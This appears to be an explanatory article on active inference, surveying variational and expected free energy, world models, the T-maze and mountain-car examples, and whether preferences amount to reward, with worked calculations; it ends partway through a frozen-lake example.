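# Active inference and learning without reward: do agents form world models, and what do measures of prediction show about goals?

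## What do active inference, reward and a world model mean?

Active inference is a theory of how an agent perceives, learns and acts. The neuroscientist Karl Friston and his colleagues developed it from the 2000s onwards as an account of the brain, and engineers have since used it to build artificial agents. In this theory, perception, learning and action all serve to keep variational free energy low. Variational free energy measures how badly the agent's model of the world fits what the agent senses. Reinforcement learning, the better-known approach to building agents, instead uses a numerical reward supplied by a designer. The learning algorithm adjusts the agent's behaviour to collect as much reward as possible.

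The contrast raises the questions of whether an agent can learn how its world works without being rewarded, and whether finding such knowledge in an agent is evidence that it pursues a goal. The answers depend on a few terms that neuroscientists, statisticians and computer scientists do not always use in the same way.

### Agents, environments and reward

Active inference and reinforcement learning describe an agent and its environment in the same basic way, which *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) sets out in full. At each time step, the environment is in some state, the agent receives an observation that depends on that state, and the agent takes an action that helps determine the next state. For a robot in a kitchen, the state includes the contents of closed cupboards, the observation is a camera image, and opening a cupboard is an action. States that the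 agent cannot see directly and must infer are called hidden states.

A policy is a rule that maps what the agent has observed and done so far to its next action, or to a set of probabilities over actions. (Writers on active inference often use the same word for a planned sequence of actions.)

Reinforcement learning adds a reward, a number from outside the agent's own model that scores each step. The aim is to find a policy with the highest expected total reward over time. Some reinforcement learning methods build an explicit predictor of the environment and try out candidate actions in it, while others adjust the policy directly from experience. Someone has to design the reward. Zhu notes that a robot's reward might combine task success, speed, energy use and safety. Without a reward, the environment is still well defined by its states, its actions and the probabilities that link them.

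### Surprise, entropy and mutual information

*Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (de Vries, 2026) introduces probability theory with a medical example that we can also use to define the other terms. A disease affects 1% of people. A test comes out positive for 95% of those who have the disease and 15% of those who do not. These numbers make up a generative model, which is a probability model of how hidden states (sick or healthy) produce observations (positive or negative). The 1% is the prior, the belief before any observation.

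Under this model the probability of a positive result is 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.15 × 0.99 = 0.158. Surprise is a technical term here for the negative logarithm of an observation's probability, so a positive result has a surprise of −ln 0.158, or about 1.85 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). A negative result has a surprise of 0.17 nats. Surprise depends on the model, so a clinic that assumed a higher rate of disease would find the same positive result less surprising.

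Entropy measures uncertainty as average surprise, with each outcome weighted by its probability. For the test result it is 0.44 nats. For the patient's health it is only 0.056 nats, because nearly everyone is healthy. Mutual information is the average amount by which learning one variable reduces the entropy of another. Here it is about 0.016 nats, so the test removes a little over a quarter of the initial uncertainty about the disease. Mutual information is the same in both directions, and it is zero when the two variables are independent. It shows that two variables depend on each other statistically, but not why. This limitation matters a good deal when researchers compute mutual information between a system's present and its future.

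In *Reinforcement Learning or Active Inference?*, Friston, Daunizeau and Kiebel (2009) argue that living things must keep surprise low because they can survive only within a limited range of states. A fish out of water, for example, is outside its range. An organism that stays within its range has a low-entropy distribution over states, and since entropy is surprise averaged over time, its average surprise must also be low. Extending this argument from bodily states to sensations requires the assumption that the senses carry enough information about those states, which they attribute to natural selection.

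The surprise of an observation can also be hard to compute in practice. The agent has to add up the probabilities of every way the observation could have come about, which is easy with two hidden states but infeasible with a room full of objects.

### Variational free energy

The way round the obstacle comes from statistics. Let Q(s) be the agent's current belief about the hidden state s, and P(s|o) the belief that Bayes' rule would yield after observation o. Variational free energy is

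F = KL[Q(s) || P(s|o)] − ln P(o).

The first part is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another, here Q(s) from P(s|o). It is the average over states, weighted by Q(s), of the logarithm of Q(s) divided by P(s|o). The second part, −ln P(o), is surprise. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match, so F is never smaller than surprise, and equals it exactly when the agent's beliefs are the correct Bayesian ones.

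After a positive test, the correct probability of disease is 0.0095/0.158, or about 6%. The table compares that belief with two mistaken ones.

| Belief that the patient is sick | Divergence from the correct belief | Surprise | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% (correct) | 0 | 1.845 | 1.845 |
| 1% (the prior, left unchanged) | 0.034 | 1.845 | 1.879 |
| 95% (the test's hit rate, taken for the answer) | 2.475 | 1.845 | 4.320 |

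The agent cannot use the formula in this form, because it contains the correct belief and the surprise, neither of which the agent can compute. But F is also the average, under Q, of ln[Q(s)/P(s,o)], where P(s,o) is the joint probability of state and observation. The generative model gives this probability directly, as 0.0095 for sick and positive and 0.1485 for healthy and positive. For the last row of the table, F is then 0.95 × ln(0.95/0.0095) + 0.05 × ln(0.05/0.1485) = 4.320, as before. An agent can therefore lower F step by step and approach the correct belief without knowing it in advance.

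*The Free Energy Principle for Perception and Action* (Mazzaglia, Verbelen and colleagues, 2022) gives another standard form: F is complexity minus accuracy. Complexity is how far the belief has moved from the prior, and accuracy is how well the belief accounts for the observation (the expected log-likelihood). For the correct belief in the example, complexity is 0.059 and accuracy is −1.786, so F is 1.845.

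Perception, in this scheme, means adjusting Q. This can close the gap between F and surprise but cannot change surprise itself, because the observation has already arrived and the model is fixed. Learning changes the model so that observations of the same kind become less surprising in future. Action changes what the agent observes next. In a 2009 simulation by Friston and colleagues, an agent's model predicted that it would travel along a Lorenz attractor, a looping, chaotic path. Nothing in the environment produced such motion, and when the researchers switched action off, random forces only pushed the agent around its resting point. With action on, the agent travelled the path because it acted to cancel the mismatch between predicted and sensed motion, so its prediction worked as a target.

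For planning, where the observations have not yet come, active inference uses a related score, expected free energy.

In *The two kinds of free energy and the Bayesian revolution*, Gottwald and Braun (2020) point out that variational free energy is one of many possible error measures with the same minimum. Saying that a belief minimises it is comparable to saying that an estimate minimises squared error, though it is easy to read more into the word "minimise". They also distinguish variational free energy from the free energy of thermodynamics, which has the same mathematical form but measures how much work a physical system can do.

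### When free energy becomes prediction error

Popular accounts often describe active inference as the minimisation of prediction error. That is correct in a special case. Millidge, Seth and Buckley (2021), in *Predictive Coding*, derive it from two assumptions: the generative model is Gaussian (bell-shaped noise around a predicted value, and a bell-shaped prior), and the agent's belief is a single best guess instead of a spread of possibilities. F then becomes, apart from constants,

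F = ½ [(observation − predicted observation)²/Σ₁ + (guess − prior guess)²/Σ₂ + ln Σ₁ + ln Σ₂],

where Σ₁ and Σ₂ are the variances of the noise and of the prior. If the variances stay fixed, the logarithms do not change, and minimising F is the same as minimising the two squared errors, each divided by its variance. Reliable signals count for more than noisy ones.

*A tutorial on the free-energy framework for modelling perception and learning* (Bogacz, 2017) describes an animal that judges the size of a piece of food from the light it reflects. The predicted light intensity is the square of the size. The animal expects a size of 3 but senses an intensity of 2, and both variances are 1. A size of 3 predicts an intensity of 9, which makes the squared-error part of F 24.5. The light alone suggests a size of about 1.41, which lowers the error part to 1.26. Its minimum is about 1.13, at a size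 of about 1.6, between the two.

The equivalence holds only under these assumptions. The disease example, for instance, has two discrete states and no squared errors. A single best guess also discards the agent's uncertainty, which is why *Predictive Coding Theories of Cortical Function* (2021) describes free energy minimisation as a version of predictive coding that uses full distributions.

### From Helmholtz to the free energy principle

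The idea that perception is a kind of inference goes back to the German physicist and physiologist Hermann von Helmholtz, who called it unconscious inference in the 1860s. He observed that the world seems to stay still when a person moves their eyes, but appears to jump when they press on an eyeball with a finger. He concluded that the brain predicts and cancels the visual effects of its own eye movements, which it cannot do when a finger moves the eye.

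According to Millidge and colleagues, the modern version of predictive coding began in 1982, when Srinivasan, Laughlin and Dubs proposed that cells in the retina subtract the part of their signal that can be predicted from neighbouring points of light and pass on only the remainder. David Mumford extended the scheme to the whole cortex in 1992. In 1999 Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard built a working network in which predictions flow down and errors flow up, and it reproduced some puzzling responses of visual neurons.

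The link with free energy came from separate work in machine learning. In the 1990s Peter Dayan, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues designed the Helmholtz machine, a neural network that learns by minimising variational free energy. In the 2000s Friston connected the two lines of work by showing that Rao and Ballard's network also minimises a variational free energy. He then extended the account from perception to action, and from brains to anything that keeps itself in existence.

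That last and widest claim is the free energy principle, which is a different kind of claim from active inference. *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2022) compares it to the principle of least action in physics. The free energy principle is a mathematical description of things that persist, so no experiment can refute it, and on its own it does not predict what any particular animal will do. To predict that, a researcher has to choose a specific generative model, which can be wrong. Active inference applies the principle to an agent. *A Factor Graph Description of Deep Temporal Active Inference* reduces it to two steps: specify a generative model, then process every observation by minimising free energy under that model. How well such an agent performs is evidence about the model and the algorithm, not about the principle.

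### What counts as a world model

"World model" is an even looser term. Zhu lists uses that range from video generators to learned simulators, and adopts a broad definition himself. A narrower definition is more useful for asking whether an agent has a world model at all. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, define a world model as any approximation to the environment's transition function whose error stays within some bound ε. The transition function gives the probability of each next state for every current state and action. If pressing a lever opens a door 90% of the time, a model that predicts 85% has an error of 0.05. The size of the bound matters because probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so any guess satisfies a bound of 1. When states are hidden, the nearest equivalent is a model that predicts the next observation from the history so far and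 the chosen action.

This definition excludes many systems that are called world models. An encoder that compresses the current camera image into a few numbers may record the position of every ball on a billiard table without containing any information about where the balls will go when the cue strikes. In a more extreme example from Zhu, an encoder turns every observation into the same constant, so its next output is perfectly predictable but contains no information. Low prediction error is therefore not enough to show that a system has a world model. A model trained on video alone predicts change, but it averages over the actions that people or machines took in the footage, so an agent cannot use it by itself to predict the results of acting differently.

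The generative model in active inference overlaps with a world model but isn't the same thing. The disease example is a generative model, but it has no dynamics. It would become a world model only if it also described how a patient's condition changes from day to day under each treatment. A transition function, which describes such changes, gives the probability that a treatment works but doesn't rank outcomes by how desirable they are.

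### Three meanings of "without reward"

Claims that an agent learns "without reward" can mean at least three things.

In the weakest sense, "reward-free" means that no external reward signal reaches the agent. Most machine-learning work uses the term this way. It still allows an intrinsic reward, a score that the agent computes from its own predictions or experience. For example, an agent that earns points for visiting places where its predictions fail is reward-free in this sense, although an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm may be training it on those points.

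A much stronger claim is that the agent has no scalar score, meaning no single number that learning pushes up or down. Hardly any modern artificial system meets this description. Neural networks usually learn by gradient descent, which adjusts a network's parameters to reduce some number, whether the network passively predicts video or plays a game. Active inference doesn't meet it either, because it minimizes free energy, which is a scalar.

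The remaining sense is that the agent has no preferences, meaning that neither its construction nor its learning makes it tend to bring about some outcomes rather than others. This sense is independent of the other two. A video predictor has a score but no preferences about the world. The agents in Friston and colleagues' 2009 paper receive no reward signal, and the paper states that it does not need reward, value or utility. But it defines the best behaviour by a probability distribution over desired states. According to Mazzaglia and colleagues, the reward in reinforcement learning belongs to the environment, whereas an active inference agent carries its preferences with it into any environment.

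Whether agents form world models without reward therefore depends on which meaning of "without reward" we use. If it means only without an external reward signal, experiments can answer the question. If it means without any scalar score, the answer is no for nearly all artificial systems, because their design includes one. If it means without preferences, an active inference agent with a built-in distribution of desired states can't test the question, however well it learns.

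## How does an active inference agent choose what to do?

The agent on the Lorenz path only had to follow a track, and never compared courses of action. An agent at a junction has to compare two possible futures before it has sensed either of them. Active inference uses a separate score for this, called expected free energy.

### Why variational free energy does not rank plans

Variational free energy takes an observation as an input, so it has no value for a future that has not yet produced one. An obvious repair is to take an average. For each plan, the agent predicts the possible observations, works out the free energy each would produce, and weights the results by their probabilities. Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, call this average the free energy of the future. If the agent's inference is exact, it equals expected surprise, which is low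 when the plan leads to outcomes that the agent's prior preferences make probable. (Prior preferences are the distribution over outcomes that the agent is built, or learns, to expect.)

This average ranks plans but doesn't account for what the agent would learn from them. Two plans with equally preferred outcomes get the same score, even if one would leave the agent much better informed. Expected free energy corrects this by subtracting the information the agent expects to gain, so a more informative plan gets a lower score, which is better. Much of the argument about the theory is over where that subtraction comes from.

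### The two forms of expected free energy

Let π be a plan, s the hidden state and o the outcome at some future step. Q(s|π) and Q(o|π) are the agent's predictions under the plan, and P_C(o) is its preference distribution. Expected free energy is

G(π) = −E[KL[Q(s|o,π) || Q(s|π)]] − E[ln P_C(o)],

where E is an average over what the agent predicts under the plan. The divergence measures how far an outcome would move the agent's belief about the state. Its average is the information gain, which is the same thing as the mutual information between state and outcome. The average of ln P_C(o) is high when the plan leads to preferred outcomes. Both terms carry a minus sign because the agent favours plans with a low G.

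The other standard form is

G(π) = KL[Q(o|π) || P_C(o)] + E[H[P(o|s)]].

Here the divergence is called risk, the gap between the outcomes the agent predicts and the outcomes it prefers. The average entropy H is called ambiguity, the uncertainty about the outcome that would remain even if the agent knew the state. In *Active Inference as a Model of Agency*, Da Costa, Tenka and colleagues (2024) compare avoiding ambiguity to looking for lost keys under a streetlight, where a person can at least see whether the keys are there.

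The two forms are equal when the preferences concern outcomes and the agent computes its beliefs exactly. Information gain is the entropy of the predicted outcomes minus the ambiguity. If we substitute this into the first formula, the entropy and the log preferences combine into risk, and the ambiguity remains as a separate term.

When an agent's preferences concern states (a body temperature of 37 degrees) rather than observations (a thermometer reading of 37), risk is KL[Q(s|π) || P_C(s)]. Risk plus ambiguity then only approximates the form with information gain, and can be larger. The gap is the average divergence between two conclusions the agent could draw about the state from the same observation, one starting from its forecast of the states under the plan and the other from its preferred distribution of states. The gap is large when the preferences put nearly all the probability on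 one state, because an agent that started from them would conclude it was in that state after almost any observation.

Da Costa and colleagues therefore state the relation as an inequality. Mazzaglia and colleagues assume the bound is tight. *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators* (2026) leaves out the extra term because it vanishes when the approximate beliefs are good.

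### The algorithm step by step

A small T-shaped maze, a standard test in this field, shows how an agent uses the score. The agent starts at the junction and has two moves. One of the two arms is baited, with equal probability for each, and a cue below the junction always correctly shows which. An agent that enters an arm stays there, while an agent at the cue can stay or enter either arm. At each step, the agent finds food with probability 0.9 if it is in the baited arm and 0.1 if it is in the other.

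The hidden state consists of the agent's position and the location of the bait. Two sets of tables describe how the maze works, and *Active inference for action-unaware agents* (2025) defines them in detail. The likelihood matrix A gives the probability of each outcome (row) in each state (column). In the column for "in the left arm, left arm baited", food has a probability of 0.9, an empty dish 0.1, and each of the two cue signals 0. The transition matrices B, one for each action, give the probability of every next state from every present state. In this maze, actions change the agent's position but not the bait's. The B matrices are a world model in the narrow sense of the previous section.

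The agent then repeats the following cycle.

1. It multiplies its last belief by the B matrix of the action it has just taken, which gives a prediction of the present state.
2. It takes in an observation, multiplies the predicted probability of each state by the matching entry of A, and rescales the results to sum to one. If it finds food in the left arm, its belief that the left arm is baited rises from 0.5 to 0.9.
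3. It runs the updated belief forward through the B matrices for each plan, converts the predicted states into predicted outcomes with A, and adds up G over the steps.
4. It turns the totals into probabilities with a softmax function, which makes the probability of a plan proportional to e^(−G). It then samples a plan or takes the most probable next action.
5. It acts, and starts again with the new observation.

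In a maze this small, the update in the second step is ordinary Bayesian inference. In larger models, the agent approximates that inference by minimising variational free energy. It then uses variational free energy to infer the state of its environment and expected free energy to choose what to do.

Some versions add two more terms to the softmax. One is a habit, a prior probability for each plan. The other is the variational free energy of each plan given the observations so far, which matters for agents that do not know their own past actions and have to infer them. In two navigation tasks, *Active inference for action-unaware agents* found that such agents could perform about as well as agents that knew their past actions.

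Scoring the plans takes the most computation, since four actions and ten steps give more than a million plans. Designers therefore often add shortcuts that are not part of expected free energy. *Schema-based active inference supports rapid generalization of experience* (Van de Maele, Verbelen and colleagues, 2026) simulates an agent in a maze with 105 locations. A higher level of the agent's model selects the next goal, and the lower level gives each location a penalty proportional to its distance from that goal, measured in the agent's learned transition model.

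### Scoring the T-maze

Suppose the agent's preferences give food a probability of 0.6, each of the two cue signals 0.15, and an empty dish 0.1. The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities act as penalties: 0.511 for food, 1.897 for each cue signal and 2.303 for an empty dish.

An agent that goes straight to an arm has an even chance of food at each step, so its expected cost is 1.407 per step, or 2.813 in total. It also learns something about where the bait is, because food is more common in the baited arm. The first observation provides 0.368 nats of information and the second another 0.146. Subtracting this information from the expected cost gives G = 2.813 − 0.514 = 2.299.

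Visiting the cue first adds 1.897 to G, but the signal removes all uncertainty about the bait, and this gain of ln 2, or 0.693 nats, is subtracted from G. The agent then enters the arm that the cue indicates and finds food with probability 0.9, which adds an expected 0.690. G is therefore 1.897 + 0.690 − 0.693 = 1.894, the lowest of the options, so the agent visits the cue first.

| Plan | Expected cost | Information gain | G | G with flat preferences |
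|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to an arm, and stay | 2.813 | 0.514 | 2.299 | 2.258 |
| Cue, then the arm it indicates | 2.587 | 0.693 | 1.894 | 2.079 |
| Cue, then the left arm whatever it shows | 3.304 | 0.693 | 2.611 | 2.079 |

The softmax gives visiting the cue a probability of 43% and visiting each arm 29%. Multiplying all the scores by 8 before the softmax would raise the cue's probability to 93%.

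The result depends on planning two steps ahead. For the first step alone, the arm scores 1.039 (a risk of 0.714 plus an ambiguity of 0.325) and the cue scores 1.204 (all risk), so an agent that planned only one step would enter an arm and be stuck there.

The choice also depends on whether the agent takes into account that it will respond to the cue. The last row of the table is a fixed sequence of actions, and it scores worse than going straight to an arm. Many active inference programs score only fixed sequences. Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries (2026), in *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, measured the effect in a maze with random transitions, where the agent could either take a small safe reward or use a cue to reach a larger one. Over 200 episodes, an agent that scored fixed sequences visited the cue 66% of the time and reached the correct goal 61% of the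 time. Agents using two methods that account for their later reactions visited the cue every time and succeeded in 94% and 100% of episodes.

The table shows that an agent that plans to follow the cue would visit it even without any credit for information. The cue helps the agent get what it prefers, so visiting it has the lower expected cost (2.587 against 2.813). Nuijten and colleagues also tested agents in a deterministic T-maze. Their agent with information-seeking terms visited the cue and found the reward in all 200 episodes, while two planners without those terms never visited the cue and succeeded about half the time. Neither of these planners could make its later moves depend on what the cue showed, so neither had any use for it. A reward-maximising planner that could do so would have visited the cue too. This weakens the researchers' conclusion that the terms are necessary for reliable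 information seeking. In their third test, a grid world with a key and a locked door, agents with and without the terms both succeeded 89% of the time.

Removing the agent's preferences among outcomes shows how information alone affects its choice. If all four outcomes have a preferred probability of 0.25, the preference term of the score is 2.773 for every plan, so the plans differ only in how much information they are expected to provide. Visiting the cue is still the most probable choice, at 37% against 31% for each arm, because the food is unreliable. If the baited arm always held food and the other never did, entering either arm would reveal as much as the cue, and all three choices would be equally probable.

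At the second step, the agent with flat preferences knows where the food is likely to be. It has nothing left to learn, so staying at the cue, entering the baited arm and entering the other arm all have the same score, and it chooses among them at random. Its A and B matrices, beliefs and planning procedure are the same as those of the agent that goes to the food. The two agents differ only in their preferences, so someone who inspected only the A and B matrices could not tell them apart.

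In *Active inference*, Sajid, Ball and colleagues (2019) ran a comparison of this kind by removing the reward signal from FrozenLake, a small grid game. The active inference agent explored to improve its model, while an agent using Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method that keeps no model of the environment, did not. A Bayesian reinforcement learning agent, which learns a model and tracks its uncertainty, behaved much like the active inference agent, so exploring without reward is not unique to active inference.

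### Learning the matrices by counting

So far the agent has known how the maze works. If it does not, it can learn the matrices by keeping a tally. Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2025), in *Active inference and artificial reasoning*, describe the standard method, in which every entry of A has a count of how often that outcome has occurred in that state. The probabilities are the counts divided by their column total. (In statistical terms, the counts are the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which describes uncertainty about a set of probabilities.)

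Suppose the agent starts with a count of 1 for food and 1 for an empty dish in the column for "in the left arm, left arm baited", so it estimates the probability of food there as ½. If it is certain that it is in that state and it finds food, the counts become 2 and 1 and the estimate rises to ⅔. If it is only 90% certain, it adds 0.9 to the food count in this column and 0.1 to the food count in the column for "in the left arm, right arm baited". The agent can learn B the same way, by counting transitions from one state to the next.

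An agent that learns in this way can also plan to learn. Expected free energy then has an extra term,

−E[KL[Q(A|s,o,π) || Q(A|s,π)]],

which is the expected change in the agent's beliefs about the matrix itself. Writers on active inference call this novelty, and call information gain about the hidden state salience. Reading the cue has salience, since it shows where the bait is today. Trying an arm to find out how often baited arms deliver food has novelty, and the lesson carries over to later visits.

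The novelty term shrinks as the agent gains experience. One more observation gives 0.193 nats of information about the true probability when the counts are 1 and 1, but only 0.024 when they are 10 and 10. The term therefore leads the agent towards combinations of state and outcome that it has rarely seen.

In *Learning action-oriented models through active inference*, Tschantz, Seth and Buckley (2020) used a simulation loosely based on how bacteria move towards food to test how an agent's way of choosing actions affects the model it learns. Agents that acted only on their preferences could get trapped when an early mistake in the model led them to places where they never encountered the evidence that would correct it. Agents that only sought information learned accurate and complete models, but used much of their experience learning things that made no difference to finding food. Agents that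 did both learned smaller models that were wrong in some respects but worked well, and were more efficient for choosing actions than the most accurate models.

Friston and colleagues add a third kind of information gain, about which of several candidate rules governs the environment. Their simulated agent sees three coloured balls, one at a time, and has to choose a colour. The correct colour is green if the centre ball is green, the left ball's colour if the centre ball is red, and the right ball's colour if the centre ball is blue. The agent prefers "correct" feedback to "incorrect" by 8 nats, which makes it about 3,000 times as probable in the preference distribution. When the agent already knows the rule and the centre ball is red, it looks at the centre ball, then at the left ball, and chooses the left ball's colour. While it continues to choose correctly, the information term also leads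 it to look at the right ball, which doesn't affect the answer.

An agent can follow the novelty term without learning a world model. *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators* presents PRIME, an exploration method that keeps novelty, drops salience and makes the preferences uniform. PRIME makes the estimates it needs without learning the environment's dynamics.

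### Does expected free energy follow from the free energy principle?

Millidge and colleagues reconstruct the usual argument that an active inference agent chooses plans with low future free energy. According to the free energy principle, everything about an organism, including whatever determines its plans, changes to minimise free energy. An organism that did not expect to choose plans with low future free energy would therefore contradict the principle. If this argument holds, curiosity follows from the same principle as perception, whereas reinforcement learning researchers usually add it as a separate bonus.

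Their objection is that "future free energy" does not have to mean expected free energy. They compare two averages over a plan's predicted states and outcomes, where P_C(o,s) is the agent's model with its preferences built in:

free energy of the future = E[ln Q(s|o) − ln P_C(o,s)]

expected free energy = E[ln Q(s|π) − ln P_C(o,s)]

The free energy of the future, like variational free energy, uses the belief the agent would hold after the observation, while expected free energy uses the belief it holds before. The two quantities differ by exactly the information gain, so Millidge and colleagues conclude that the curiosity in expected free energy is built into its definition.

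They go further and argue that the free energy of the future penalises exploration, because it can be written as an inaccuracy term plus information gain. Whether it does depends on how the designer puts preferences into the model. If the preferences are a distribution over outcomes and inference is exact, the inaccuracy term subtracts an equal amount of information gain, so the two cancel. This leaves the expected cost in the table above, which gives no weight to information for its own sake. Either way, averaging free energy over the future does not produce curiosity.

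Millidge and colleagues also object that expected free energy is usually smaller than expected surprise, whereas variational free energy is an upper bound on surprise. A low expected free energy therefore does not guarantee low surprise. In the T-maze, for example, going straight to an arm has an expected free energy of 2.299 but an expected surprise of 2.813. *A free energy principle for a particular physics* (2019) does derive expected free energy as an upper bound, but on the surprise of the agent's own future internal and active states. Millidge and colleagues are writing about the surprise of its observations, so the two results do not directly contradict each other.

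Kenny (2026), in *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles*, derives planning without expected free energy. He treats future states and observations as hidden variables, like past states, and has the agent minimise a single divergence between its beliefs and its model. For the past, this divergence is variational free energy. For the future, it measures how far the agent's predicted states are from those expected under its model, and the agent can choose the plan whose predicted states are closest to its preferred ones. One advantage is that standard methods for minimising such a divergence are guaranteed to lower it at every update, whereas expected free energy has no such guarantee.

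Kenny also finds a fault in the usual derivation, which needs two approximations to get from the average of variational free energy to the form with information gain. The first treats the agent's belief after a future observation as the same as its belief before it. The second replaces the model's joint probability of states and outcomes with the agent's updated belief about the states multiplied by the preferred probability of the outcome. Together, they make states and outcomes independent, so observations would carry no information about states and the information gain in the derived form would be zero.

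Replacing expected free energy with Kenny's divergence removes the guarantee of curiosity. He writes that minimising the divergence can be expected to increase information gain but is not guaranteed to. In the T-maze with flat preferences over states, his planning rule gives the cue and the arms the same score, because the predicted states are equally uncertain whichever way the agent goes.

The defenders' main argument starts from physics, predates Kenny's paper and does not use the approximations he criticises. Da Costa and colleagues call an agent precise if the full course of events in its environment determines everything it senses and does. When events are discrete and the events s determine both the observations o and the actions a, P(s,o) = P(a) × P(s|a). Rearranging gives −ln P(a) = ln P(s|a) − ln P(s,o), and the average of the right-hand side over possible futures is an expected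 free energy in which P(s,o) serves as the preferences. A precise agent is therefore more likely to take actions with lower expected free energy. *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* (2022) reaches a similar conclusion for a class of physical systems, whose most likely paths look as if they maximised information gain while minimising cost. Friston and colleagues cite this line of work as the source of the formula in their 2025 paper.

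This answers the objection that expected free energy has no derivation, but the result is limited. Its "preferences" are the distribution of futures that tend to occur with this agent in this environment, so the result holds whether or not the agent represents preferences or computes scores. With discrete outcomes, the assumption of precision also makes ambiguity zero, because the environment's full history determines the observations. The agents that researchers simulate instead use a coarse description of the world with a noisy likelihood matrix, such as the 90% chance of food in the T-maze, and the theorem does not show that expected free energy is the right score for them.

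Nuijten and colleagues defend the link to variational free energy in another way. They keep the objective and change the model by adding "epistemic priors", which raise the prior probability of plans that keep future states uncertain, of states that give clear observations, and of observations that are informative about the model's parameters. Minimising ordinary variational free energy under this enlarged model amounts to minimising expected free energy plus a term for complexity. *Parameter Learning in Active Inference via Variational Message Passing* (2026) extends the construction so that the agent also seeks information about its transition probabilities. The result is useful to engineers, who can plan with the same software they use for perception. It is weaker as an explanation of curiosity, because curiosity is still built in, now through the model's priors. These priors are formulas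 chosen to produce the desired terms, and they depend on beliefs the agent is still working out.

This dispute also affects how much weight an agent should give to information. In expected free energy, one nat of information always offsets one nat of log preference. If the formula follows from a principle about living things, this fixed ratio predicts how curious animals should be. If designers added the information term by hand, they can weight it as they like. The prediction is hard to test, however. Sajid and colleagues note that active inference has no separate setting for the balance between exploration and reward, but that the precision of the agent's priors plays a similar role. A researcher who infers an animal's preferences from its behaviour can therefore make them sharper or flatter until they fit almost any amount of curiosity.

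## Is active inference really free of reward?

The T-maze agent that goes to the food and the one that ends up choosing at random differ only in their preference distributions. A designer wrote both distributions, just as a designer writes the reward in reinforcement learning. It is therefore unclear whether active inference has removed reward from the explanation of behaviour or only moved it to another part of the model.

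### The car that expected to be on the hilltop

The claim that reward is unnecessary goes back to the 2009 paper in which Friston and colleagues simulated the agent on the Lorenz path. Their main test was the mountain-car problem, a standard exercise in reinforcement learning. A car has to park at the top of a hill, but its engine is too weak to climb straight up from the valley. It first has to move away from its goal by reversing up the opposite slope, then use the momentum from the run down to climb the hill.

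A typical reinforcement learning algorithm would reward the car for parking and learn a value function, which gives the total future reward to expect from each combination of position and velocity. Friston and colleagues instead chose a desired distribution of states, a bell shape centred on the parking place at zero velocity. They then added forces to the training environment and adjusted them until the car's long-run distribution of states was close to the desired one. The agent spent 16 trials in this environment with its own controls switched off. Random pushes moved the car away from the parking place, the added forces brought it back, and the agent learned a model of this motion.

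The researchers then removed the extra forces, stopped the learning and switched the controls on. The agent's model still predicted that the car would travel to the parking place. The environment no longer moved the car there, so the agent acted to cancel the difference between the predicted and the sensed motion. The car backed up the far slope, gathered speed, climbed the hill and stayed there, even in a simulated wind.

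The result depended on how firmly the agent held its expectation. When the researchers lowered the precision of the agent's predictions about its own motion, the car rocked back and forth for longer than it needed to. With still less precision, the car never left the valley.

The agent did all this without a reward signal or a value function. But the researchers had solved much of the control problem when they designed the training forces, because forces that bring the car from the valley to the hilltop already make it back up first. In effect, the agent learned from a demonstration. The desired distribution also ranks states, as a reward does, and Friston and colleagues acknowledge that the training environment has an implicit cost function. For an agent that no one has trained, they propose that value is negative free energy, so rewards are just sensory states the agent visits often.

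### Control without a cost function

Friston, Adams and Montague (2012), in *What is value*, generalised the method by showing how to replace a cost function with beliefs. Engineers usually define a control problem by a cost function, which scores how bad each state is and so is a reward with the sign reversed. In the paper's simpler version, the researcher takes the policy that minimises cost and writes it into the agent's model as a belief about which state follows which. The agent expects to move as that policy would move it and chooses the action whose sensory result best fits this expectation, so it behaves exactly as the optimal policy would. But someone has to find the optimal policy first, usually by minimising a cost.

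The paper's other version needs only a goal. The agent believes it will end in a certain state, and its model runs backwards from there to find the states that could have come before. For the mountain car, the model has 1,024 combinations of position and velocity and five levels of acceleration, and the final state is "parked, at zero velocity". The agent infers which accelerations would lead to that state. This is much closer to planning from scratch, though the belief about the final state has the same effect as a cost on the final state.

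*Free Energy, Value, and Attractors* presents another solution to the problem, in which the agent is given a cost function directly and finds the parking place almost immediately. This method avoids learning a value function, but someone still has to specify which states are good. Friston and colleagues wrote in 2012 that they aimed to accommodate optimal control within active inference, not to offer an alternative way of carrying it out.

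The agent also "expects" its goal in a different sense than it did in 2009. The car had a single model, which wrongly predicted that it would be at the hilltop until the agent made the prediction true. The T-maze agent has a realistic forecast of each plan's outcome and a separate preference distribution. That distribution gives food a probability of 0.6, which the agent uses only to score plans, not to forecast how likely it is to get food.

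### Turning rewards into preferences

Sweeney, Ruiz-Serra and Harré (2025), in *Decision, Inference, and Information*, define the utility of an outcome as the logarithm of its preferred probability. We can also go the other way and build preferences from any list of rewards r(o):

P_C(o) = e^(r(o)) / Z,

where Z is the sum of e^(r(o)) over all outcomes, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and averaging over what a plan is likely to bring gives

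E[ln P_C(o)] = E[r(o)] − ln Z.

Since ln Z is the same for every plan, ranking plans by expected log preference is the same as ranking them by expected reward.

Suppose an agent on a frozen lake gets a reward of 1 for reaching a goal, 0 for staying on the ice and −1 for falling into a hole. Z is then 4.086, and the preferred probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The table compares three plans, assuming that the outcome reveals the state exactly. The information gain is then the entropy of the outcome, which is 0 nats for staying put, 0.673 for the short cut and 0.562 for the careful route.

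| Plan | Expected reward | Expected log preference | G | G with rewards multiplied by 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay on the ice | 0 | −1.408 | 1.408 | 4.018 |
| Short cut (60% goal, 40% hole) | 0.20 | −1.208 | 0.535 | 2.545 |
| Careful route (25% goal, 75% ice) | 0.25 | −1.158 | 0.595 | 2.456 |

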